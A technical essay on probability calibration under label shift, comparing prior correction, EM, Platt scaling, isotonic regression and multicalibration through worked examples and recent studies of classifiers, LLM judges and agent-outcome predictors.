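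A perfect classifier scores 1. The paper's constant is twice as large, so a perfect classifier would score 2 there, but models rank the same either way. The limits restrict the score to frequencies that could occur. Without them, the expression in brackets would be equivalent to ordinary log loss on balanced data, which gives weight to every possible frequency, however extreme.

For a range from 1% to 50% positives, the results are:

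| Detector | AUROC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "negative" | 0.5 | 0.851 |
| Two-score detector, overconfident (0.95 and 0.05) | 0.8 | 0.863 |
| Two-score detector, calibrated (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.893 |

Both versions of the detector have the same AUROC and the same accuracy on a balanced test set. Their averages over the range differ because the overconfident version starts flagging "high" scores once 5% of cases are positive, when most of those flags are still wrong, while the calibrated version starts at 20%.

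The formula also covers unequal harms. Let $c$ be the probability above which flagging a case is worthwhile. The developer converts the scores to a population where the share of positives is $1-c$ instead of one half, and multiplies the second expectation by $c/(1-c)$. The result is the average net benefit, measured in units of one correctly flagged positive. Because it is calculated case by case, its confidence intervals are easy to bootstrap.

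The score is calculated as if users know the current class frequency and correct the probabilities for it, so it does not measure the harm of leaving them uncorrected. Without correction, the calibrated two-score detector would be 80% accurate at every frequency, which is worse on average than never flagging anything.

Flores and colleagues applied the approach to predictions of death among intensive-care patients. The model separated survivors from non-survivors better for African American patients than for white patients, as measured by AUROC. But at equal death rates, its decisions were less accurate for African American patients across the whole range, because its predictions for them were badly miscalibrated. Miscalibration had almost no effect on accuracy for white patients. Only about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so the sample is too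 small to generalise from.

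## How label-shift error compares with differences between calibration methods

Neither a better calibration method nor more calibration data can remove label-shift error. Methods that use the same calibration set all estimate the probability of each class in the source.

Platt scaling (fitted by maximum likelihood), isotonic regression and histogram binning all make the average prediction on the calibration set equal the share of positives in that set. For any score with this property, the ECE in deployment is at least $|q-p|\times(1-\text{separation})$, apart from sampling error. Switching between the three methods can lower this minimum only if it raises the separation.

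The formula also gives a break-even point. If one method's ECE is lower than another's by $a$, label shift causes an error of the same size when the frequency of positives changes by

$$|q-p|=\frac{a}{1-\text{separation}}$$

For an advantage of 0.01 and the two-score detector's separation of 0.36, the break-even shift is 1.6 percentage points, so moving from 50% positives to 48.4% adds as much error as the better method removes. With a separation of 0.9, the break-even shift is 10 points, so the choice of method matters more for very accurate classifiers. The version of the detector calibrated at 5% positives has a separation of about 0.10, and its break-even shift is 1.1 points, from 5% to 6.1%.

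The better method may still be better after a shift, because the shift affects both methods. But beyond roughly the break-even point, a method with a source ECE of 0.01, combined with prior correction for the new class frequencies, has a smaller error than a method that is perfectly calibrated on the source but not corrected for the shift. Prior correction can also enlarge source errors, but for a shift this small it enlarges the error in each probability by at most 7%.

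### How far apart the methods are

*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, includes at least a dozen for two-class problems. The differences between the common ones are often small. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), the ECE was 0.157 without calibration, 0.039 with Platt scaling and 0.032 with isotonic regression. At the two-score detector's separation, a label shift of 1.1 points would cause as much error as the difference between Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and a shift of 18 points would cause as much as Platt scaling removed.

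More calibration data can widen the differences between calibration methods. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compared linear, affine and quadratic scaling on 104 two-class datasets. The three performed similarly with few calibration examples, but quadratic scaling, the most flexible, performed better than the others with more. The extra examples let it follow the source probabilities more closely.

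Many comparisons of calibration methods cannot measure label-shift error because their calibration and test sets have the same class frequencies. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) tests five methods on 30 two-class problems and samples each class separately to keep its share the same in every set. This isolates the differences between methods, but the measured errors apply to deployment only if the class frequencies are the same there.

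*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration methods on eight tasks under real changes, such as new scanners and locations. Adding some unrelated images of textures to the calibration set improved calibration after the shift but often worsened it on the source data. Once the study accounted for the added images, it found no significant differences between the methods. Class frequencies changed in four of the eight tasks, but always together with something else, so the study does not show how much of the error came from label shift.

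*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the gap between temperature-based and more flexible methods narrowed as shifts in the images became more severe. Under severe shifts, calibration sometimes left models worse calibrated than before. These were not label shifts, but the results show that a ranking of methods on source data may be a poor guide to how they compare in deployment.

### Resampling compared with recalibration

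Liu's experiments with resampled training data allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of error. Liu trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on five datasets, with and without balancing the training data, and tested them at the original class frequencies. Liu also recalibrated the models trained on SMOTE data with Platt scaling and isotonic regression. The table shows the ECE, averaged over both types of model:

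| Dataset | Share of rare class | No resampling | Undersampling | SMOTE, then Platt | SMOTE, then isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pima | 34.9% | 0.108 | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| credit-g | 30.0% | 0.093 | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| phoneme | 29.3% | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| adult | 23.9% | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| yeast_ml8 | 1.4% | 0.008 | 0.395 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

On average, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression differed by 0.004. On every dataset, the increase from undersampling was at least about four times the gap between the two recalibration methods.

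Undersampling also discards data, so label shift may not explain the whole increase. On yeast_ml8, undersampling left only about 50 training examples, and Liu attributes the ECE of 0.395 mainly to this small sample because another random sample of the same size gave 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the test cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of class frequencies.

The change in class frequencies could account for the error. The share of positives fell from 50% in training to 1.4% in testing, and for that change the closed formula would give an ECE of 0.395 if the separation were 0.19. Sample size can still matter, because a small training set tends to produce a weaker classifier with a lower separation.

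Other ways of balancing the classes harmed calibration much less than undersampling did. The average ECE was 0.064 after duplicating examples of the rare class, 0.061 after SMOTE and 0.058 after giving the rare class more weight in training. If these models had learned probabilities for a balanced population, their errors should have been much closer to those from undersampling. A likely reason for the smaller errors is that tree ensembles fit their training data so closely that extra copies of an example mainly affect predictions near it.

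This may also help explain why prior correction failed after SMOTE. Liu corrected the gradient-boosted models from 50% to the original frequencies, and their average ECE changed from 0.090 to 0.096. On the adult dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the examples within the rare class. But duplicating examples, which leaves the distribution within each class unchanged, had a similarly small effect on the ECE. The models' probabilities probably never reflected a 50% frequency, so correcting from 50% went too far.

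### Correcting the frequencies before changing the method

Öhman and Koufakou measured how much of the error a change in class frequencies could remove before any recalibration on target labels. They trained separate models on three emotion datasets, made up of Reddit comments, film subtitles and social media posts, and applied each model to the other two datasets. With five emotions, this gave 30 transfers. The excess Brier score is the transferred model's score minus that of a model trained on the target dataset, after both have received the same kind of correction:

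| Correction | What it uses from the target | Mean excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.112 |
| Shift computed from class frequencies | frequencies in the training set | 0.055 |
| Fitted intercept | labelled examples | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | labelled examples | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | labelled examples | 0.023 |
| EM | unlabelled examples | 0.122 |
| Calibration on the source, then EM | unlabelled examples | 0.125 |

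Correcting for class frequencies alone removed about half of the excess error and improved 28 of the 30 transfers. The gain of 0.057 is about seven times the difference between the best and worst of the three methods that used target labels.

The fitted intercept did better than the computed shift partly because it also corrects other errors that move all the log-odds in the same direction, such as when a model underestimates the probability of fear on unfamiliar text. Even the computed shift may correct for more than a difference in how often people express an emotion. If one dataset's annotators apply the label "fear" more readily, that also raises the label's recorded frequency.

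Miscalibration accounted for 0.088 of the original 0.112, and a loss of ability to separate the classes accounted for the other 0.024. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot restore lost separation, which is consistent with the 0.023 that remained after isotonic regression.

The averages combine pairs of datasets with very different results. From social media posts to Reddit comments, an intercept cut the excess from 0.172 to 0.008, and the more flexible methods did no better. From subtitles to social media posts, the excess fell from 0.191 to 0.081 with an intercept, 0.080 with Platt scaling and 0.047 with isotonic regression. For fear alone, the remaining excess was 0.098 with Platt scaling and 0.039 with isotonic regression. The choice of method can therefore matter a lot when the relationship between scores and probabilities has an unusual shape.

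EM made the average slightly worse, even after calibration on the source. This suggests that poor source calibration was not the main problem. Texts expressing the same emotion probably differ too much between the datasets, and these differences distort EM's estimates of the class frequencies.

With film subtitles as the target, about 50 randomly chosen labeled texts worked nearly as well as the full development set. Rare emotions in the Reddit comments needed larger samples because small ones often contained no positives. When samples were guaranteed to contain both classes, 25 texts were nearly enough.

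### Calibrated overall but not on each benchmark

Pooling data from populations with different class frequencies can hide errors in all of them. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, used the commercial model Jev to detect alignment failures, such as a language model deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. For each response, Jev gave a probability that the failure had occurred. Over all 31 benchmarks combined, the ECE was 0.047, but the median ECE within a benchmark was 0.168. Because the benchmarks are small, even perfect calibration would have given a median of about 0.074. On 24 of the 31, the ECE was above the 95th percentile of what chance alone would produce.

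The pooled ECE is low because Jev's probabilities are too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors cancel when they share a bin. The share of positives ranges from about 9% to 94% across benchmarks, and the median gap between Jev's average probability and a benchmark's share of positives was 0.125. A benchmark's ECE cannot be smaller than this gap, so the wrong average accounts for much of the error. A single calibration curve fitted to the pooled data would leave most of that error in place, whichever method produced the curve.

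Jev ranked the cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905 in the calibration analysis and 0.886 in the paper's main results. Label shift produces good ranking with a wrong average, but this pattern does not prove that label shift was the cause. Jev had no calibration set for these tasks, and the benchmarks differ in what counts as a failure as well as in how often failures occur.

EM lowered the median F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. Guo, Deng and colleagues conclude that Jev's scores do not reveal a simple change in class frequencies. But F1 does not measure calibration, and correcting the probabilities can lower it. When 5% of cases are positive, the uncorrected two-score detector has an F1 of 0.29 if it flags everything above 0.5. After prior correction, its probabilities are exact, but it flags nothing at the same threshold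 and its F1 is zero. Judging EM's effect on calibration would require the ECE or Brier score before and after it.

Choosing a new threshold with ten labelled cases per benchmark raised the median F1 to 0.793, but the improvement came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On benchmarks with validated labels, the new threshold lowered F1 by 0.025, so ten labelled cases are not always enough to improve on the default threshold.

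### When existing miscalibration matters more

The strongest evidence against giving priority to class frequencies comes from Iqbal and colleagues. They resampled five test sets to class frequencies drawn at random around those of the training data. Under moderate shifts, Jev's top-label ECE changed by −1.0 to +1.4 percentage points on average, compared with a resampled control without a shift. Under much stronger shifts, it rose by only 0.5 to 2.5 points. Without a shift, top-label ECE was already 9.5 points on financial sentiment and 27.9 points on hate speech.

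They also compared corrections under moderate shift, both for Jev and for DeBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned on each task. The table shows the top-label ECE for some of these combinations:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | EM | True target frequencies | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
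| Jev, hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.183 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Jev, question types | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| DeBERTa, financial sentiment | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| DeBERTa, hate speech | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.037 |

On financial sentiment and hate speech, temperature scaling on labelled source data reduced the error more than knowing the exact target frequencies did, for both Jev and the fine-tuned classifier. On question types, knowing the exact frequencies helped Jev, but temperature scaling did not.

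These results are consistent with the break-even calculation, which compares methods that have all been fitted to source data. The uncorrected models here had not been calibrated, and calibrating them made a difference of far more than 0.01. For a poorly calibrated model, labelled source data can help more than knowing the deployment frequencies. But knowing the frequencies still lowered Jev's ECE on hate speech by 0.088.

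Top-label ECE may also understate the effect of the shifts, because errors in different classes can cancel. The Brier score and log loss use the probabilities of all classes, and Iqbal and colleagues report these too. The table shows how much each measure changed for Jev, multiplied by 100, under moderate and strong shifts:

| Task | ECE, moderate | ECE, strong | Brier, moderate | Brier, strong | Log loss, moderate | Log loss, strong |
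|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents (CLINC150) | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Intents (HWU64) | +0.2 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −7.3 |
| Financial sentiment | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Hate speech | −1.0 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +3.7 | −10.8 | +19.7 |
| Question types | +1.4 | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +3.7 | +5.3 |

Most changes in the Brier score are also small, but they don't necessarily confirm the result, because both scores also depend on how difficult the cases are. If easy classes become more common, the scores can improve while calibration gets worse. On HWU64, the strong shift raised the ECE but lowered both scores.

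A score can also stay the same when the error is large, as with the two-score detector's Brier score. Scoring corrected and uncorrected probabilities on the same shifted data would measure this error, but the published Brier and log-loss changes are for uncorrected probabilities only. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the calibration of individual classes. Their results show that moderate shifts changed top-label calibration little on average, but not how large the errors in the class probabilities were.

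The averages also hide some damaging shifts. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of the development cases, then measured the error rate among accepted cases after each shift. For Jev on hate speech, a single shift raised this error rate by up to 22 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, the largest increase was 35 points, on financial sentiment.

### How a mismatch can reverse a ranking

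If the calibration and test sets have different class frequencies, a worse calibration method can outscore a better one because its bias happens to shift its predictions towards the test frequencies. Temperature scaling can benefit in this way because it largely keeps the model's training frequencies, which may be closer to the test frequencies than the calibration set's are.

Suppose a model with the two-score detector's true and false positive rates learned correct probabilities from data with 40% positives, and will also meet 40% in deployment. It outputs 0.727 for "high" and 0.143 for "low". The developer's calibration set, however, is half positive. Platt scaling fits that set exactly and outputs 0.8 and 0.2. Temperature scaling cannot do so, and its best fit outputs 0.717 and 0.155. The class-probability ECE then depends on how the developer compares them:

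| Comparison | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Test set with 50% positives | 0 | 0.064 |
| Test set with 40% positives, no correction | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| Test set with 40% positives, prior correction from 50% to 40% | 0 | 0.063 |
| Test set with 40% positives, both refitted on weighted calibration data | 0 | 0 |

Platt scaling is much better calibrated than temperature scaling on balanced test data. At the deployment frequencies, temperature scaling is better, but only because it fitted the calibration set badly. After prior correction, Platt scaling is better again, because temperature scaling's outputs already mostly reflect 40% positives, and correcting them from 50% to 40% adjusts for the same shift twice. If the developer instead weights the calibration set to 40% positives and refits both methods, both are exact. The original comparison therefore measured how closely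 each method matched the calibration set's class frequencies, not which method would work better with suitable data.

### A fair comparison

To separate the effects of method and class frequencies, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Record the class frequencies of the training, calibration and test sets, and estimate a plausible range for deployment.
2. Weight the calibration examples to match the test set's class frequencies, and refit every method. If refitting is impossible, apply prior correction to the outputs, starting from the frequencies that those outputs reflect.
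3. Compare the methods on the test set. The difference between their scores is the method difference.
4. Weight the test set to each plausible deployment frequency. Score each original calibrator there with and without a correction for the new frequency. The difference is the label-shift error.
5. Report both differences on the same scale.

In step 2, it is useful to compare a method's average prediction on the calibration set with the share of positives there. If the two clearly differ, as they do for temperature scaling in the example, correcting from the calibration set's frequencies will not work properly. Some methods may still do badly after refitting because they cannot represent the required probabilities, and that error counts as part of the difference between methods.

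The Brier score or log loss should be the main measure in steps 3 and 4, with class-probability ECE alongside. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that grade answers, also treats ECE as secondary, because a constant prediction can score well on it just by matching the class frequency. Such a prediction is still uninformative even when the frequency is correct. In an extreme example from *MASH-Bench* (2026), on classifying mass-shooting risk, a classifier corrected with the true class frequencies still identified no cases in the highest-risk class on one data source, because its scores there contained no useful information.

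Weighting the test set in step 4 isolates label shift. As Flores and colleagues note, weighting by class does not change the distribution within each class, so the label-shift assumption holds exactly. Scoring corrected and uncorrected predictions on the same cases prevents differences in difficulty from affecting the result. For the two-score detector at 5% positives, the difference in Brier score is $0.160-0.043=0.117$, all of it due to the wrong class frequencies.

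Testing only a few sets of deployment class frequencies can be misleading. With 50 sets, Iqbal and colleagues found that moderate shifts raised Jev's top-label ECE on financial sentiment by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's. Averaged over 2,000 sets, the difference was only 0.4 points. The effect varied widely between sets, so a comparison should report the effect's spread as well as its average.

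## When more than the class frequencies has changed

If the examples within a class look different in deployment, prior correction gives wrong probabilities even when it uses the true class frequencies. Methods that estimate the frequencies from unlabelled data also get the frequencies wrong, because they treat the change within classes as a change in frequencies. This may have happened with EM on the emotion datasets and on Jev's benchmarks.

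Suppose the two-score detector is still used on a population that is half positive, but the negatives become harder, so that 40% of them get a "high" score instead of 20%. The detector now gives 60% of all cases a "high" score. Matrix inversion and EM both treat the increase as extra positives, and estimate the frequency of positives as $(0.6-0.2)/0.6=67\%$.

| Probabilities | "High" | "Low" | ECE |
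|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Corrected for the estimated 67% | 0.889 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Intercept fitted to deployment labels | 0.735 | 0.148 | 0.082 |
| Truth | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0 |

A "high" score is weaker evidence than before, so the probability assigned to it should fall, but the correction raises it. The uncorrected probabilities would have been more accurate.

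If the negatives change in the same way and the frequency of positives really drops to 5%, the estimated frequency is 37%, and "high" gets a corrected probability of 0.70. The true probability is 0.095. Correcting with the exact frequency of 5% gives 0.174, which is much closer but still almost twice the true probability.

### Checking the label-shift assumption

Under label shift, adding one constant to every log-odds removes all the calibration error of a classifier that was calibrated in the source. A developer with deployment labels can test whether label shift explains the error by fitting an intercept. In the example above, the fitted intercept reduces the ECE only from 0.100 to 0.082, so something other than the class frequencies must have changed. The intercept also has the wrong value. Under label shift it should equal $\operatorname{logit}(q)-\operatorname{logit}(p)$, which is zero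 here because the class frequencies stayed the same, but the fitted value is −0.37.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, applied the intercept test to loans from LendingClub. They trained models on loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted. The ECE was between 0.071 and 0.081, close to the 0.077 rise in the default rate. A single intercept reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029.

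Passing the test is weak evidence when the classifier is weak. These models had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.66, so most of their predictions were close to the average default rate, and matching the average was bound to remove most of the error. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore combined the intercept with other signals, using rules they fixed in advance:

- If an intercept at least halves the ECE and brings it to 0.05 or below, the main problem is the class frequencies or the overall level of the probabilities.
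- If a model trained on target data has an AUROC at least 0.05 higher than the source model on the same test cases, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed.
- If the second condition holds and calibration is still poor after the intercept, both may have changed.

Models trained on 2016 loans were only 0.008 to 0.016 better, which is evidence against a large change in the relationship. To find out what the audit could miss, the researchers changed some of the 2016 labels using a rule based on debt and credit score. Only the strongest version, which changed 9.2% of the labels, produced a clear response, and only in the random forests, so the audit would have missed smaller changes.

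The result also does not explain why the default rate rose. The dataset includes only loans with a final outcome, so it omits loans that were still being repaid. If the 2016 loans had less time to finish, early defaults could be overrepresented among them. Shoeibi and colleagues could not distinguish this effect from a real increase in defaults.

A more direct check is to compare the scores within each class. If 50 labelled negatives from deployment include 20 "high" scores instead of the expected 10, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors. The check is much weaker for a rare class. At 5% positives, a random sample of 200 cases contains about ten positives, so a fall in the true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.7 would change the expected count by only one case, which is too small a difference to detect. Labelling mainly the cases with high scores would find more positives, but their scores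 would no longer represent the class.

Without any labels, a developer can check whether different estimates of the class frequencies agree. Take a detector with three scores:

| Score | Positives | Negatives in the source | Negatives in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Suppose half of the deployment cases are positive, and the detector scores 35% of cases "high", 45% "medium" and 20% "low". The share of "high" scores implies that 50% of cases are positive, while the share of "low" scores implies 80%. Under label shift, the two estimates would agree, apart from sampling error. The "medium" scores are even clearer evidence that more than the class frequencies has changed, because both classes produced them 30% of the time in the source, so no mixture of the two could produce 45%.

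Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, because harder negatives can change the scores exactly as extra positives would, and the estimates then agree on the wrong frequency. This always happens with the two-score detector, which has only one share to match and one frequency to adjust. The check works only if the classifier has more distinct outputs than classes.

### Label shift in the task is not label shift in correctness

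When the class is "the answer is correct", a change in the mix of questions that lowers accuracy usually also changes what correct answers look like. The drop in accuracy is then not pure label shift, and correcting every confidence for the new accuracy is not justified.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on class A and 50% accurate on class B. It has high confidence in 80% of its correct answers on A and 40% of its correct answers on B. When half of the cases belong to A, the share of correct answers with high confidence is

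$$\frac{0.5\times0.9\times0.8+0.5\times0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5}=\frac{0.46}{0.70}=66\%$$

If only 10% of cases belong to A, the share falls to $0.252/0.54=47\%$, because more of the correct answers now come from B. Label shift holds for the classes A and B but not for "correct" and "incorrect".

To see how much this matters, suppose also that 20% of wrong answers have high confidence in both classes. The developer calibrates on equal numbers of A and B, where accuracy is 70%, and deploys where 10% of cases are A and accuracy is 54%:

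| Probability of being correct | High confidence | Low confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.885 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| Corrected from 70% to 54% accuracy | 0.794 | 0.335 | 0.090 |
| Truth | 0.733 | 0.439 | 0 |

The correction removes almost none of the error, even though it uses the exact accuracy in deployment. It makes high confidence values more accurate, but low ones go from slightly too high to much too low.

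The developer can avoid this by correcting for the original classes. If they weight each calibration example by its true class (0.2 for A and 1.8 for B) and recompute how often predictions at each confidence level are right, they get exactly 0.733 and 0.439.

A change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of calibration error. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves this with two targets that have the same accuracy and the same distribution of scores as the source. In one, the scores are perfectly calibrated. In the other, answers with a score of 0.75 are right 25% of the time and answers with a score of 0.25 are right 75% of the time, so the calibration error is 0.5.

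### When the true frequencies are not enough

Two studies from 2026 corrected predictions with true frequencies, which removes any doubt about whether the frequencies were estimated badly.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* examines predictors that stop a coding agent's run early once they give success or failure a probability of at least 0.95. The data covers ten agents on 500 software tasks from the standard coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The predictors were trained on nine agents and applied to the tenth, and their log-odds were then corrected using the tenth agent's true success rate.

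Across all agents, the average overconfidence of the "failure" predictions fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but the published counts suggest that nearly all of the drop came from one agent, gemini-3-pro. All of its test runs counted as successes, so the correction set its failure probabilities to zero and removed an error of 0.96 on 25 predictions. For the other nine agents, the average gap was about 0.04 both before and after the correction. The overconfidence of the "success" predictions also barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.017.

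Two errors were especially persistent after the correction. When the predictor forecast success for OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, its average confidence was about 0.97, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. The correction reduced this gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.186 to 0.142. For "failure" predictions about Anthropic's claude-opus-4.6, it reduced the gap from 0.111 to 0.105.

The study then repeated the test for every possible pair of agents, training predictors on the other eight and applying them to that pair. After correction, the median gaps were 0.138 for gpt-5-mini and 0.111 for claude-opus-4.6. Each agent's gap had the same sign in every usable repetition (nine for gpt-5-mini and eight for claude-opus-4.6). The signs also stayed the same when the study changed the tasks or the confidence threshold. The claude-opus-4.6 result is less certain because the first test had only 41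 such predictions for that agent.

Most agents did not have errors this large. In a typical pair of agents, the corrected gaps differed by 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure, both below the 0.05 that the study had set as its criterion for a general problem. The two errors also did not reappear on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, but the predictor made no confident success predictions about gpt-5-mini there, so none could be tested. Still, on SWE-bench Verified, knowing an agent's exact success rate was not enough to calibrate predictions about it. One possible reason is that gpt-5-mini's failed runs look more like other agents' successes than those agents' own failures do.

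The other study concerns language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. When a document contradicts what the model has learned, the system must choose between the two answers. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a selector that gives each candidate answer a probability of being correct. They trained it on data in which 25% of documents were right. A user who expects a different share $\pi$ can enter it, and the selector adds $\operatorname{logit}(\pi)-\operatorname{logit}(0.25)$ to the log-odds of every answer taken from a document.

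On GRACE, the paper's own benchmark, 25% of the documents were right, as in training. The selector's ECE was lowest when $\pi$ matched this true share, at 0.029 with the language model Qwen and 0.054 with Llama. It rose steadily as $\pi$ moved away from 25% in either direction.

On ClashEval, an outside benchmark, only 11.4% of documents were right. With Llama, setting $\pi$ to the true share lowered the ECE only from 0.35 to 0.31. The selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Pham and Tran attribute this to a change in the documents themselves. GRACE uses facts from a knowledge graph, while ClashEval uses prose passages in which someone has altered numbers, dates or names, sometimes only slightly. The selector had not learned how reliable its signals were on such text.

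The ECE on ClashEval was also lowest at the true share. If the correction works best at the true share, it moves the probabilities in a useful direction, but label shift may still not hold, and the corrected probabilities may still be poor.

The correction is also incomplete by design, because the selector leaves the probability of the remembered answer unchanged. If the document and the model's memory disagree, at most one can be right, so a more reliable document should make the remembered answer less likely.

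### When there are no deployment labels

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests label-free correction on language models that judge other models' answers. Each judge gives the probability that an answer is correct. The paper calibrates these probabilities in one domain, such as mathematics, and applies the calibration in another, such as summarisation. It covers 13 judges, eight domains and 1,176 transfers.

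The audit first created artificial label shift by lowering the share of correct answers without changing the scores within each class. Platt scaling on the source had a Brier score of 0.233. Correcting for the shift with EM reduced it to 0.214, and using the true frequencies reduced it to 0.173. EM therefore helped when its assumption held, but it achieved only about a third of the improvement possible with the true frequencies.

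On real changes of domain, it did harm. The table shows results for the main set of 448 transfers, compared with the judges' original scores:

| Method | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then EM | source | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
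| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

The difference in class frequencies probably explains part of the gap between the two source methods, because Platt scaling carries the judge's source-domain accuracy into the target domain. EM should have corrected this, but instead it removed the entire benefit of Platt scaling.

The audit concludes that a change of domain is not label shift. That is very likely true, but small samples may have contributed to EM's failure. In the real transfers, EM estimated the frequency from only 16 unlabelled scores, and the Platt scaling it relied on used 24 labels. The artificial test used 200 source examples. Most of the judges were also small open models with poor original scores, so the size of the gains may not carry over to stronger judges.

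Weighting the source examples to resemble the target, the standard remedy for covariate shift, did not help either. A simple classifier could usually tell source questions from target questions perfectly, so no source examples were similar enough to the target to justify more weight.

No method can remove the need for an assumption. The paper proves this with two versions of a target in which every input is identical. In one version 25% of the answers are correct, and in the other 75% are. The unlabelled data are the same in both, so any method must output the same probability for both, and that probability is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

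A probe for video models shows how badly an estimate from unlabelled data could go wrong. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of a video-language model to predict whether the video shown so far is "ready", meaning that it contains the evidence needed to answer a question. In the training data, 68.8% of video windows were ready. The researchers then applied the classifier unchanged to an outside benchmark, OVO-Bench, where 13.1% were.

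The probe still ranked the windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748. But its average score was 0.94, it classified 99.3% of windows as ready, and its ECE was 0.81. Label shift alone would have lowered a calibrated probe's average score to below 0.69. The scores rose instead, so the new videos must have changed them in some other way.

Ben-Ami and colleagues explain why label-free methods cannot fix this. Because the model called 99.3% of windows ready, black-box shift estimation would estimate that nearly all windows are ready, or give an impossible figure above 100%, and the correction would raise the scores further. EM would have a similar problem, since about four in five scores were above 0.9. Temperature scaling would leave the same windows above 0.5.

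Refitting only the intercept on eight labelled videos fixed the threshold and raised accuracy from 13.8% to 86.5%. This stopped the false alarms, but the yes-or-no decisions were still no better than calling every window "not ready", which would have been 86.9% accurate. On test data already balanced between ready and not ready, the same refit slightly lowered accuracy.

### Calibrating within groups

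When the change is mainly in the inputs, multicalibration can help. It requires the probabilities to be calibrated not only overall but also within each of many groups defined by the input, such as age groups, regions or topics:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[Y-f(X)\mid f(X)=v,\;X\in g\bigr]\approx0\quad\text{for every score }v\text{ and every group }g$$

Here $f(X)$ is the predicted probability, and the groups may overlap. The formal definition in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) allows a larger error in smaller groups, which have fewer examples.

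The example with classes A and B shows why this protects against covariate shift. Suppose that A and B are now topics that the developer can recognise from the question. Calibrating within each topic gives these probabilities of a correct answer:

| Topic | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.973 | 0.692 |
| B | 0.667 | 0.429 |

Confidences calibrated separately for each topic remain correct for any mix of topics. If topic A falls from half of the questions to a tenth, their average falls from 0.70 to 0.54, which is the true accuracy. The original calibration, which ignores topics, would give an average of 0.63.

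The same property makes multicalibration useful for estimating how common something is. If $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ is the ratio of an input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, then under covariate shift

$$\mathbb E_q\bigl[Y-f(X)\bigr]=\mathbb E_p\bigl[w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\bigr]$$

The left-hand side is the error from estimating the frequency of positives by averaging the predictions. If the shift changes only how common each group is, $w$ is constant within each group, and calibration within the groups makes the right-hand side zero. The developer doesn't need to know $w$ or the target in advance.

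In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) prove that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased estimates under covariate shift. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment in US states from census survey data and when they classified political texts from four countries with a language model.

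Linder and colleagues warn that the calibration data should cover the main features that may differ between target populations. Calibrating a classifier by age and region does not protect it against a change in income within those groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration to reduce the biases of language models that compare two answers, but the guarantee again covers only biases that the chosen groups can capture.

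Multicalibration does not correct label shift, because under label shift even probabilities that are exact for the source data are wrong in deployment. It also can't prevent errors caused by other changes in the probability of a label given the input, such as a new definition of the disease.

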